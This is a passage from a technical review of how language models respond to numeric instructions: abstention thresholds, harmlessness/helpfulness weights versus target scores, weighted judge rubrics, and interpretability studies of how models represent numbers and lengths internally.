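Moon reports that GPT-4o in this study abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should have answered every question. The prompt's wording may partly explain the result. It presented abstaining as getting expert advice and attached no penalty to it, so abstaining might seem sensible at any threshold.

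Under the rule, one extra point of confidence should offset one point of threshold. Among the other models, it offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. DeepSeek came closest on this measure, but it also had the most gradual response ($\tau=39$). Raising its threshold by 40 points would increase its abstention rate on a given question from 50% to only about 73%.

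### Why the studies differ

Two other studies, as Moon summarises them, agree more with the small-model results. Using the RiskEval evaluation, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty for errors changed. In the I-CALM study, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models' decisions to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

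The I-CALM result is odd for a model that follows the rule, because rewards and penalties both work by moving the threshold. If abstaining earns $r$ and an error costs $L$, answering pays when $p-(1-p)L>r$, or

$$p>\frac{r+L}{1+L}$$

A reward of 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer give a threshold of 75%, and so do a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 1. Moon's models were also offered a reward for abstaining, but they barely responded when it grew from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon suggests that the size of the reward matters much less than whether there is one. That would fit a model that treats the reward as a hint that abstaining is welcome.

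Model strength explains part of the disagreement. Moon gave the released versions of the four small models 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with the same rule that Kalai and colleagues used. None of the small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. The rule's wording can't explain this difference because it was identical in both tests, though the questions and graders were not.

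Size alone isn't enough, though. Two 32-billion-parameter models in Moon's tests had flat abstention rates, while the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B responded clearly in the multiple-choice study, but only after Kumaran and colleagues changed its prompt. With the prompt they used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. They had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it rarely abstained. Their results show that some models can respond to the threshold with a suitable prompt, so a user shouldn't expect the same from the first wording they try.

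The task may also have helped, because abstaining was a numbered option like any other in the multiple-choice test, and the model was instructed to estimate its confidence first. Moon cites a 2025 finding by Wu and colleagues that models made better choices when the decision was split into answering, estimating confidence, and working out which choice has the higher expected score.

Finally, the studies measure different things. The threshold had a statistically clear effect on GPT-4o, yet the model was still 34 points off at 80% confidence. A model can also score well without responding to the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 on the penalty scale at $t=0.75$, far better than the frontier models, though on easier questions. But its abstention rate was 40% at $t=0.5$, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9. It chose well which questions to decline, and happened to decline a suitable number for $t=0.75$.

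### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold $t$. In the version that Moon tested, the model answers every question. The software then measures the model's confidence in each answer as P(True) and uses questions with known answers to convert it into an estimated chance of being right. It shows the answer only if that estimate exceeds $t$. Coverage can't rise as $t$ rises, because the software applies every threshold to the same estimates.

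The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The gain is the average score per question under the original rule, minus the score from always abstaining.

| $t$ | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Gain, "I abstain" line | Gain, external threshold | Gain, perfect choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
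| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, where it scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods did about as well as never answering. Most of the advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions, because the two methods were about equally good at choosing which questions to answer when they answered the same number.

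These results also depend on having suitable questions with known answers. Moon converted P(True) using questions from the same set as the test. When the conversion used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and the test used PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, the external threshold at 0.75 did worse than always abstaining. When the conversion used PopQA and the test used TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still did well at 0.5. Unconverted P(True) also scored below always abstaining.

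Stated confidence can replace P(True) when a service doesn't provide token probabilities. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested this with eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen used 200 questions with known answers to look for a threshold that would keep the error rate among answered questions below 20%, with 95% confidence. Only three combinations had such a threshold, and none had one for a 10% limit. In two of the three, the model was so accurate that it could answer over 93% of the questions.

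An error limit of this kind is looser than a threshold on each question. In the ten-question example, a model could answer the seven questions it is most sure of and its expected error rate would still be below 20%, even though its chance of being right on the seventh is only 60%. The instruction "Answer only if you are more than 80% sure" would allow it to answer just four.

Shen's thresholds didn't carry over between subjects either. With a threshold chosen on school science questions, the error rate among accepted answers to questions about common misconceptions exceeded 20% by 1 to 31 percentage points across the five models tested.

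Better calibration can't fully solve this problem. Shen proves that adjusting confidence figures without changing their order doesn't change which combinations of coverage and error rate are possible. Such an adjustment therefore can't help with a model that states 95% for right and wrong answers alike.

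## Target scores and weights: be 80% harmless, 20% helpful

The prompt "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" can give two target scores or two weights. If the numbers are target scores, a grader should give the reply about 80 out of 100 for harmlessness and about 20 for helpfulness. If they are *preference weights*, they set how much each aim matters relative to the other, without setting an amount of either. The model should then give up a point of harmlessness only if it gains more than four points of helpfulness.

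If the numbers are weights, only their ratio matters, so 40/10 means the same as 80/20, and 90/90 means only that the two aims are equally important. If they are target scores, 40/10 sets lower targets than 80/20, and 90/90 means the reply should be very good on both aims.

### Training a model on target scores

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained models to read target scores. They started with Open Assistant, a public set of conversations in which people had rated each reply for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. Their method has four steps:

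1. Train one model to predict a reply's ratings, as whole numbers from 0 to 9.
2. Use that model to label the replies in several sets of conversations, including one that had no such ratings.
3. Fine-tune a second model to write each reply, given the user's prompt and the reply's own labels, written out as text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
4. Have the second model write new replies at quality 9, label them with the scores they actually earn, and train it again on the results.

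The label always describes the reply that follows it. The software finds replies that score 6 for humour and trains the model to produce them after "humor:6", so nobody has to write replies to match a given score. A user can then put the desired scores in the same place.

Most of the tests set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0, so they provide little evidence about the values in between. One test varied the toxicity setting, using 100 provocative prompts. At settings of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a classifier gave the replies average toxicity scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores rose with each setting, but only by 0.041 in total, and over half of that increase came between 0 and 3. This looks like a compressed response, although a 9 on the training scale need not correspond to a 1 on the classifier's.

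Changing the humour setting altered the model's replies abruptly on one prompt and more gradually on another. When asked for a joke, the model said it didn't know any if humour was set to 6 or below, but told one at 9. When asked how to spend a day, it gave a plain list at low settings, added a quip at 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't enforce a match between the reply and the requested scores. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, trains the model towards a target distribution. By Bayes' rule, for a prompt $x$, a reply $y$ and requested scores $a$,

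$$P(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that the scoring model would give this reply the requested scores, and the second is how likely the reply is regardless of those scores. The software samples several replies to each prompt and uses them to move the model towards this distribution.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) labelled each reply in the training data with scores for aims such as harmlessness and helpfulness. The scores came from reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's preferences. The researchers rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounded them to one decimal place, and added each to the prompt after a marker for its aim. Few replies scored highly on both aims, so the researchers gave the model ambitious targets, had it write more replies, discarded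 those that fell short on every aim, and trained it on the rest.

### What a weight asks for

A weight has no such label, because no single reply is "an 80% reply". Its usual definition is a weighted sum. Let $J_1$ be a reply's harmlessness and $J_2$ its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and let $w$ be the weight on harmlessness. A perfect follower picks the attainable reply with the highest value of

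$$wJ_1+(1-w)J_2$$

Its choice depends on which pairs of scores are attainable. Suppose they lie on the straight line $J_1+J_2=1$, so that each gain in harmlessness costs an equal amount of helpfulness. Then

$$wJ_1+(1-w)(1-J_1)=(1-w)+J_1(2w-1)$$

This is the same expression as in the earlier guessing example, where the best strategy was always to give the more likely answer. The best choice is $J_1=0$ if $w$ is below 50%, and $J_1=1$ if $w$ is above 50%, whether it is 51% or 99%. At exactly 50%, every reply on the line is equally good.

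Now suppose the attainable pairs lie on a quarter circle, $J_1^2+J_2^2=1$. The weighted sum is largest at the point that lies in the same direction from the origin as the pair of weights:

$$J_1=\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}\qquad\qquad J_2=\frac{1-w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the square root is about 0.825, so the best reply scores 0.97 for harmlessness and 0.24 for helpfulness.

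| Weights (harmless/helpful) | Best scores on the straight line | Best scores on the quarter circle |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Any point on the line | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 60/40 | 1 and 0 | 0.83 and 0.55 |
| 80/20 | 1 and 0 | 0.97 and 0.24 |
| 90/10 | 1 and 0 | 0.99 and 0.11 |

A model can therefore show a step response and still be following a weight correctly, as with a threshold. Even on the quarter circle, the correct response isn't proportional to the weight. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 80% to 90% adds only about 0.02 to harmlessness but more than halves helpfulness.

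A flat curve can also be correct, if one reply is the best available on both aims. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) came close to this case in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, where they trained a model to summarize posts. One reward model scored each summary's quality, and another scored its faithfulness to the post. Their model wrote nearly the same summaries however the two scores were weighted. Even separate models, each trained for a single pair of weights, differed only slightly.

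We can therefore judge a response to weights only against the possible trade-offs. The best of these form the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes where neither score can rise without the other falling. The front is usually unknown, but an experimenter can partly check a model by collecting replies written at many different weights and scoring them all with the weights 80/20. The replies written for 80/20 should have the highest average total. If those written for 60/40 score higher, the model could have produced better replies for 80/20 than it did.

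A weighted sum also rules out some compromises that a user might want. Suppose only three replies are possible, with harmlessness and helpfulness scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The middle reply always totals 0.4 and the better of the other two totals at least 0.5, so no pair of weights, even 50/50, selects the middle one.

The effect of the weights also depends on how each aim is measured. If a developer doubles every helpfulness score, 80/20 weights have the same effect that 67/33 weights had before. A prompt that gives the weights but not the scales doesn't specify how much harmlessness is worth a given amount of help.

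### Turning weights into target scores

Users of Rewards-in-Context choose weights, but the model takes target scores as input, so software has to convert the weights into scores. The simplest conversion is proportional, so a weight of 80% becomes a target 80% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. On the quarter circle, this sets both targets lower than necessary, because a reply can score 0.97 and 0.24 instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

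Yang and colleagues therefore derived conversions for a family of curved fronts that includes the quarter circle. They also proposed a simpler rule, in which every aim with at least an equal share of the weight gets the top score and the others get less. Since the rescaled scores run from about −4 to 4, the same 80/20 request can reach the model as three different pairs of numbers:

| Conversion | Position in the range | Scores in the prompt |
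|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.80 and 0.20 | 2.4 and −2.4 |
| Quarter circle | 0.97 and 0.24 | 3.8 and −2.1 |
| Top score for the main aim | 1.00 and 0.40 | 4.0 and −0.8 |

In tests with Llama 2 7B, the last two worked about equally well, and both worked better than the first. The method took 153 hours of processor time, compared with 1,477 for training five separate models, each for one pair of weights.

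The weakness of Rewards-in-Context is that its target scores are tied to the reward model that produced the labels. Lee and colleagues scored existing replies from several methods with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. It had apparently learned to write replies that particular reward models score highly, which is not quite the same as being harmless or helpful.

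Several later methods put the weights in the prompt. Lee and colleagues begin each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and use reinforcement learning with the weighted sum as the reward. They concentrate training on the weights that the model currently handles worst. The model no longer needs a conversion rule, because a reply gets a higher reward whenever it makes a better trade-off at the stated weights. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still fine-tunes a model on SteerLM-style lists of target scores, but as a baseline for its own model, which users steer with signals computed from examples or a description of a concept.

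A number called a weight may still be a score in disguise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, trained a small network to choose suitable weights for each prompt, so that users don't have to. The weights it learns from come from the reward scores $r_k$ of replies that people preferred:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=1$, a reply that scores 2 on one aim and 1 on the other gets weights of 73% and 27%, as does a reply that scores −1 and −2. The weights describe what a reply is relatively good at, which may not match the priorities that would make it the best choice.

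### Other meanings of "80% harmless"

A model that has not been trained on such prompts has to work out what the percentages mean. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the line "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" comes before a question about how to make a bomb. There are at least five ways to read it:

| Reading | What a perfect follower would do |
|---|---|
| Target scores | Write a reply that a grader scores 80 for harmlessness and 20 for helpfulness |
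| Weights | Choose the reply with the highest weighted sum, probably a refusal |
| Degree | Write a mostly harmless reply, with no exact amount in mind |
| Share of the text | Make four sentences in every five harmless |
| Frequency | Refuse in 80 calls out of 100 and help in the other 20 |

The last two readings would be dangerous here, and it is hard to imagine a developer wanting them. Context can therefore exclude some readings, and so can the numbers. "80% harmless and 70% helpful" adds up to 150%, so it can't divide one text or one set of calls into two parts, and it looks more like target scores or degrees. But 80 and 20 add up to 100, which fits most of the readings.

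The safest way to settle what the numbers mean is to state it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' prompt describes each aim and adds, "When objectives conflict, prefer the ones with higher weights." This makes clear that the numbers are weights, but the rule uses only their order, so a model that followed it literally would treat 51/49 and 80/20 alike. The reward during training gives the size of the weights a meaning. The explanation still helped, since the trained model covered less of the range at the extremes without it.

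When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their trained model listed animals at 100% helpful, listed them and advised checking local laws and licences at 50/50, and refused at 100% harmless. These answers fit both the weights reading and the degrees reading. Replacing 80/20 with 40/10 would help to tell the two apart, because it halves the degrees but keeps the relative weights the same. An experimenter would have to send the same prompt many times to detect the frequency reading.

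### Prompting models without training them on weights

Lee and colleagues also gave their weighted prompts to the model they had started from, a version of Llama 2 7B with ordinary fine-tuning. Its replies barely changed as the weights changed. They then asked a model trained to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness to weigh humour against helpfulness instead, and did the reverse with another model. The replies of these models covered a range four to five times as wide. This shows that better trade-offs were available, so the starting model was not following the weights correctly. But Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and the result may not hold for current models.

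Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, tested newer small models. They asked for helpfulness and humour with weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, and plotted the scores that two reward models gave the replies. Prompting alone produced good scores overall, but the points were poorly spread along the Pareto front. Methods that train models on the two aims, including Rewards-in-Context, produced smooth, evenly spread points but generally lower scores. The researchers conclude that prompting gives limited control.

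That may be right, but uneven spacing is weak evidence for it. As Lee and colleagues note, earlier work on optimization found that maximizing a weighted sum can produce very unevenly spaced points even when the weights are evenly spaced. If the best possible trade-offs between the two scores form a straight line, a model that followed its weights perfectly would put nearly all its points at the two ends. A better test of obedience would be to check whether each reply has the highest weighted total of all the replies under the weights it was given.

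Luo and colleagues propose handling the weights outside the prompt. Their software runs the model once for each aim and combines the token probabilities according to the weights. It then adjusts the weights as the text grows, to help whichever aim is behind:

$$w_k^*=\frac{w_k\,e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-R_j/\tau}}$$

Here $R_k$ is an estimate of how well the text so far serves aim $k$. With $\tau=1$, the value used in the tests, weights of 80/20 become about 60/40 once the first aim's estimate is one unit higher than the second's. This may give better-balanced replies, but the user's 80% is only the starting weight.

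### Judges and decisions with weighted criteria

Weights are also common in grading, where a rubric for an LLM judge may specify how much each criterion counts. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses a judge that returns one score from 0 to 100, with weights of 60% for correctness, 20% for faithfulness, 15% for completeness and 5% for clarity. If the judge follows these weights, a given loss of correctness should lower the score 12 times as much as an equal loss of clarity. An experimenter could test this by swapping those two weights, keeping the answer fixed, and checking whether the score changes by the expected amount.

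Many systems don't ask the judge to do the weighting. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. Software then adds up the weights of the criteria passed and divides by the total weight of all the criteria. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) also allows negative weights, for faults. In its example, an answer earns 50 points by scoring 4 and 2 on criteria with weights of 10 and 5, then loses 30 by scoring 3 on a fault with a weight of −10. The maximum is 60, so the final score is 20/60, or 33%. But according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric judges typically count every criterion equally.

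*JudgeProfile* (2026) compares giving a judge a written rubric with calculating the weighted score outside the judge. The researchers fitted weights for 87 attributes to labelled pairs of replies and kept the six attributes with the largest weights. One method turned the six into written criteria for the judge, and the other refitted their weights and applied them outside the judge. The second method did better by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points on three models. This small advantage doesn't show how well a judge follows a stated weight of 60%, because the two methods differ in more than where the weights are applied.

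A judge could also ignore the weights without anyone noticing. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on each one fixed and tried two other ways of combining the judgments, neither of which gave a consistent improvement. If an answer that is good on one criterion is usually good on the others, most sets of weights will rank the answers in much the same way. A test of whether a judge uses the weights therefore needs answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another.

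Choices between options make such a test easy to build. Suppose apartment A scores 9 for price and 3 for commute, and apartment B scores 5 and 8. If price has weight $w$, then

$$A=9w+3(1-w)=3+6w\qquad\qquad B=5w+8(1-w)=8-3w$$

The totals are equal at $w=5/9$, or about 56%. A model that follows the weights should choose B below that value and A above it. A model that only checks which weight is larger will switch at 50%, so it will get 52/48 wrong. Correct answers to this problem would still not show that a model applies weights when it writes a reply, because it must then produce and score the options itself. Moon's small models showed a similar gap between comparing bare numbers and applying a threshold to a real question.

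Target scores can also guide a choice between options. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses a distance formula, rather than the model's own choice, to select the reply whose attributes are closest to a set of target values. Without any alignment to the targets, the model's choices matched high targets better than low ones, which the researchers attribute to its training. The formula reduced this bias, but accuracy on one dataset still fell significantly when the target had six attributes.

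## What happens to the number inside the model

If a model is asked for formality 6 and writes a letter that a judge rates 4, the response curve can't show where the error occurred. The model may have failed to distinguish 6 from nearby values when it processed the prompt, or it may have represented 6 correctly but failed to write accordingly. To separate these possibilities, researchers examine the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

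Findings about activations can support three different claims:

- The activations arrange numbers in order of size.
- The spacing is even, so 6 is as far from 5 as 3 is from 2.
- The output depends on this arrangement, so shifting it changes the output by degrees.

Evidence that a model keeps numbers in order doesn't show that it spaces them evenly, and neither property shows that the model uses this representation to produce its output. A model could keep the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in perfect order but bunch the large ones together, and base its output on something else.

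### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a value from activations. It is usually linear, which means it predicts the value as $w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to examples with known values. A probe can fit those examples well even if the activations don't encode the value. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a linear probe to 26 numbers in models with 4,096 activations per token, and the fit was perfect at every layer because there were so few numbers. If a probe also works on new examples, that shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

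An *intervention* changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers can add a multiple of some direction $u$ to an activation $h$, giving $h+\alpha u$, or replace $h$ with the activation from a run on another prompt. If the output changes as predicted, the activations at that point can affect the output.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used both methods on facts that models recall, such as birth years and populations. In Llama 2 13B, a probe using seven directions accounted for 91% of the variation in the birth years the model gave. The researchers then pushed along single directions. As the push along one of them grew, the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year rose from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012. Across 100 new people or places per property, the average Spearman correlation between the push and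 the answer was 0.84 for birth years and 0.65 for populations.

The order was mostly right, but the amounts were erratic. The first step upwards raised the population given for Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 10 million. Larger pushes gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which are familiar figures for the populations of China and the world. Pushing along a birth-year direction also shifted the year of death (a correlation of 0.68), which is partly reasonable because lifespans are limited. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, so some directions may represent "larger" or "smaller" in general.

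### Logarithmic spacing

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) had six models repeat numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and found the direction along which the activations varied most. Even spacing would make each gap between neighbouring groups ten times the previous one, while logarithmic spacing, in which equal ratios take up equal distances, would make the gaps equal. From one gap to the next, the size changed by a factor of between 0.54 and 1.33, depending on the model, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic or even more compressed. In five of the six models, the numbers were in nearly perfect order along this direction, with Spearman correlations of 0.93 to 0.97.

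The result depends on the method. When the researchers used a probe fitted to the numbers' values, the factor ranged from 1.15 to 14.9, presumably because this kind of probe stretches the scale to match them. In two of the models, random strings of letters also lined up by length almost as well as numbers did (0.89), so some of the order may reflect how many tokens a number takes.

Cacioli compared the distances between the models' internal representations of all pairs of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which avoided having to choose a direction. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between their values explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One possible cause is that small numbers are much more common in text, so a network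 with limited precision gains more by separating them finely. Cacioli confirmed that small numbers were more common in a sample of web pages, but didn't test whether this causes the spacing.

The effect of logarithmic spacing on behaviour depends on how the model uses the number. If each equal step in the activations added an equal number of words, requests for 100, 200, 400 and 800 words might produce 200, 300, 400 and 500, which is a compressed response. On a formality scale, the step from 1 to 2 would be 4.5 times as large as the step from 6 to 7. SteerLM's toxicity scores, which levelled off at higher settings, may be an example of this compression.

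But logarithmic spacing does not have to produce a compressed response. Suppose the model compares the requested length with the length so far, and both are spaced logarithmically. The two would match at the right point, so the average output could be proportional to the request. The compression would instead show up in the errors. Because large values lie closer together, the model would miss by roughly the same percentage at every length, such as 10 words in 100 and 100 in 1,000.

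### Digit by digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in arithmetic. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were wrong in only one digit, often not the last. The model also made errors about as often when comparing two numbers that differed only in the hundreds digit (8%) as when comparing two that differed only in the units digit (6%).

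The researchers therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe predicted a point on a circle, with the digit $t$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

The probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A similar probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

The researchers then moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle while Llama processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". This adds 5 to the digit, ignoring any carry, so changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Changing the whole value instead gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. The digits evidently affect the output, but because exact answers were rare, the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

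If a model used only the digits to control length, it would sometimes write 200 or 800 words when asked for 300, but rarely 290. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes made this kind of error in the test-tube task, but the length experiments showed little sign of it. Averages could hide occasional digit errors, though, so a better check would be to plot the lengths of many replies to the same request and look for clusters at lengths that differ from the requested number by one digit.

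A model can encode a number's individual digits and also space numbers logarithmically. Cacioli found that logarithms explained far more of the distances between numbers inside the model than digit counts did, but that comparison doesn't rule out a code for the digits themselves.

### Information the model fails to use

Models can correctly represent which of two numbers is larger and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time, but the models' written answers were right 50% to 70% of the time. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number.

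Comparing the probes with the written answers is somewhat unfair to the models, because the probes were trained on this task and the models saw only one example in the prompt. Fine-tuning the models raised the average accuracy of their written answers from 57% to 92%. Also rewarding them for making the comparison easy to probe raised it to 95%. So most of the problem was the models' failure to use information they could learn to use. GPT-4.1, a larger model, got 94% right without this training.

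Cacioli found a similar gap for durations and distances. The networks spaced them as logarithmically as plain numbers, yet Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at saying which of two was larger. The models may have had trouble converting between units, since they represented equal amounts, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, quite differently.

He also pushed Llama's activations along a direction for size while the model compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At an early layer, the push changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, four times the effect of a random push. At a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had little more effect than a random push. The comparison therefore depended more on the early layer than on the layer with the clearest pattern, at least along the direction he tested.

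### How a model tracks the width of a line

Better evidence that a model uses an internal quantity comes from a task that models learn from ordinary text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model continuing one has to detect when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

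A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the average activations for the 150 possible counts lie on a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions, rather than on a straight line. Groups of activations respond to overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger.

The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the width of the line. The comparison takes place in attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers together and adding up the results. If the count $c$ and the width $k$ were each a position on a straight line, the score would be $c\times k$, which just keeps growing. If they are angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_k$ on a circle, the score is

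$$\cos(\theta_c-\theta_k)$$

which is highest when the two match. The actual curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same. Some heads rotate it so that the score peaks a little before the line is full. Several heads with different peaks together estimate how many characters are left, and later layers compare that estimate with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Removing the six dimensions mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks. Replacing the activations for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the heads also respond to "@@", which marks a position in records of code changes, and inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the line break. On all three claims, then, the results for this task are that the counts are in order, their spacing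 is uneven, and the output depends on them.

Other models may not do this equally well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### From "10-word" to the end of the sentence

Claude had to infer the line width from earlier lines. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) traced a number that the user states. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always hit targets of up to ten words. For a target of 24 words, its median error was under four words.

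To find where the network stores the target, researchers paired prompts that differed only in the number. Suppose one prompt specifies 6 words and the other 10, and both replies begin with the same five words. The researchers stopped the longer reply after those five words, copied in activations from the 6-word prompt, and measured how strongly the model then favoured "telescope" as the next word. Copying the activations of "-word", the token after the number, had a large effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none after that. The target therefore moves from the number to the next token, where later parts of the network use it.

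Three attention heads at layer 18 use information from that token. Their combined output rises smoothly as the sentence nears the requested length, whatever that length is, and peaks just before the end. The target and position curves also line up much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The same heads also work with lengths that the prompt doesn't state. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would have the same length. The researchers took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activations at the end of each string with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the length of the shorter strings. The researchers tried every length from 10 to 24, so the results are close to a response curve for an internal quantity.

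These experiments are good evidence that a requested length can act as a quantity inside a model, at least for short texts. A 300-word reply also needs a plan for its content, and the model seems to have some estimate of how long that content will run. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in replies with no requested length. On school mathematics problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B missed by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. The average reply was 227 tokens long, and pushing the activations by different amounts along the probe's direction moved that average steadily from 155 to 283. But they didn't test random directions as a control, and they point out that the model may not normally use this estimate. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that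 scaling certain hidden units also changes the length of the output.

A formality setting can't work in quite this way, because the model has nothing to count down. A confidence threshold does require a comparison, but the intervention on Gemma described earlier doesn't show how the model represents the threshold.

### Whether text can carry quantities

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild's argument that language is a poor medium for quantity rests on a result from information theory. Suppose a question about some data has $m$ possible answers, and a written description leaves $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about which is right. Then any model that sees only the description has an error rate of at least

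$$\frac{\eta-1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

Suppose an insurer's losses could be any of 1,024 figures, and the statement "losses rose sharply" leaves 256 of them equally likely. That is 8 bits of uncertainty, so a model of any size must guess the figure wrong at least 70% of the time.

As explained earlier, this limit doesn't apply to a number in the prompt. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that a prompt can contain the data but argue that the model still handles them with habits learned from prose, that large sets of records don't fit in a prompt, and that nobody can trace an output back to the records behind it.

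The internal evidence is relevant to the first of these replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to count characters even though its tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. It could learn this because the lines in wrapped text actually have a particular width, rather than only describing one. Text contains some quantities directly, including lengths, counts and positions, and a model can learn to track them from text alone.

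This doesn't answer the objections about large records or tracing, and the failed comparisons of durations show that an orderly representation may not be enough. The argument is also stronger for style settings than for word counts. The length of any text can be counted, but few letters are labelled 6 out of 7 for formality, so a model has much less evidence to learn from about what that number means.

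## How the values seen in training shape the values in between

A model learns what a control value means from examples, but no training set contains every value a user might ask for. Suppose developers train a model on requests for 100, 200 and 400 words until it can write to all three lengths. A user might then ask for 300, 190 or 800 words.

The model may have learned a separate response for each trained value. In that case, it has no learned response to a request for 300 words, and it might use the response for a nearby value or do whatever it did before the training. Or it may have learned one function that turns any number into a length. The table shows what to expect in each case, assuming that a model with separate responses uses the one for the nearest trained value.

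| Request | Separate responses | One function |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words, between trained values | 200 or 400 words | About 300 words |
| 190 words, close to a trained value | 200 words | About 190 words |
| 800 words, beyond the trained values | 400 words | Not determined |

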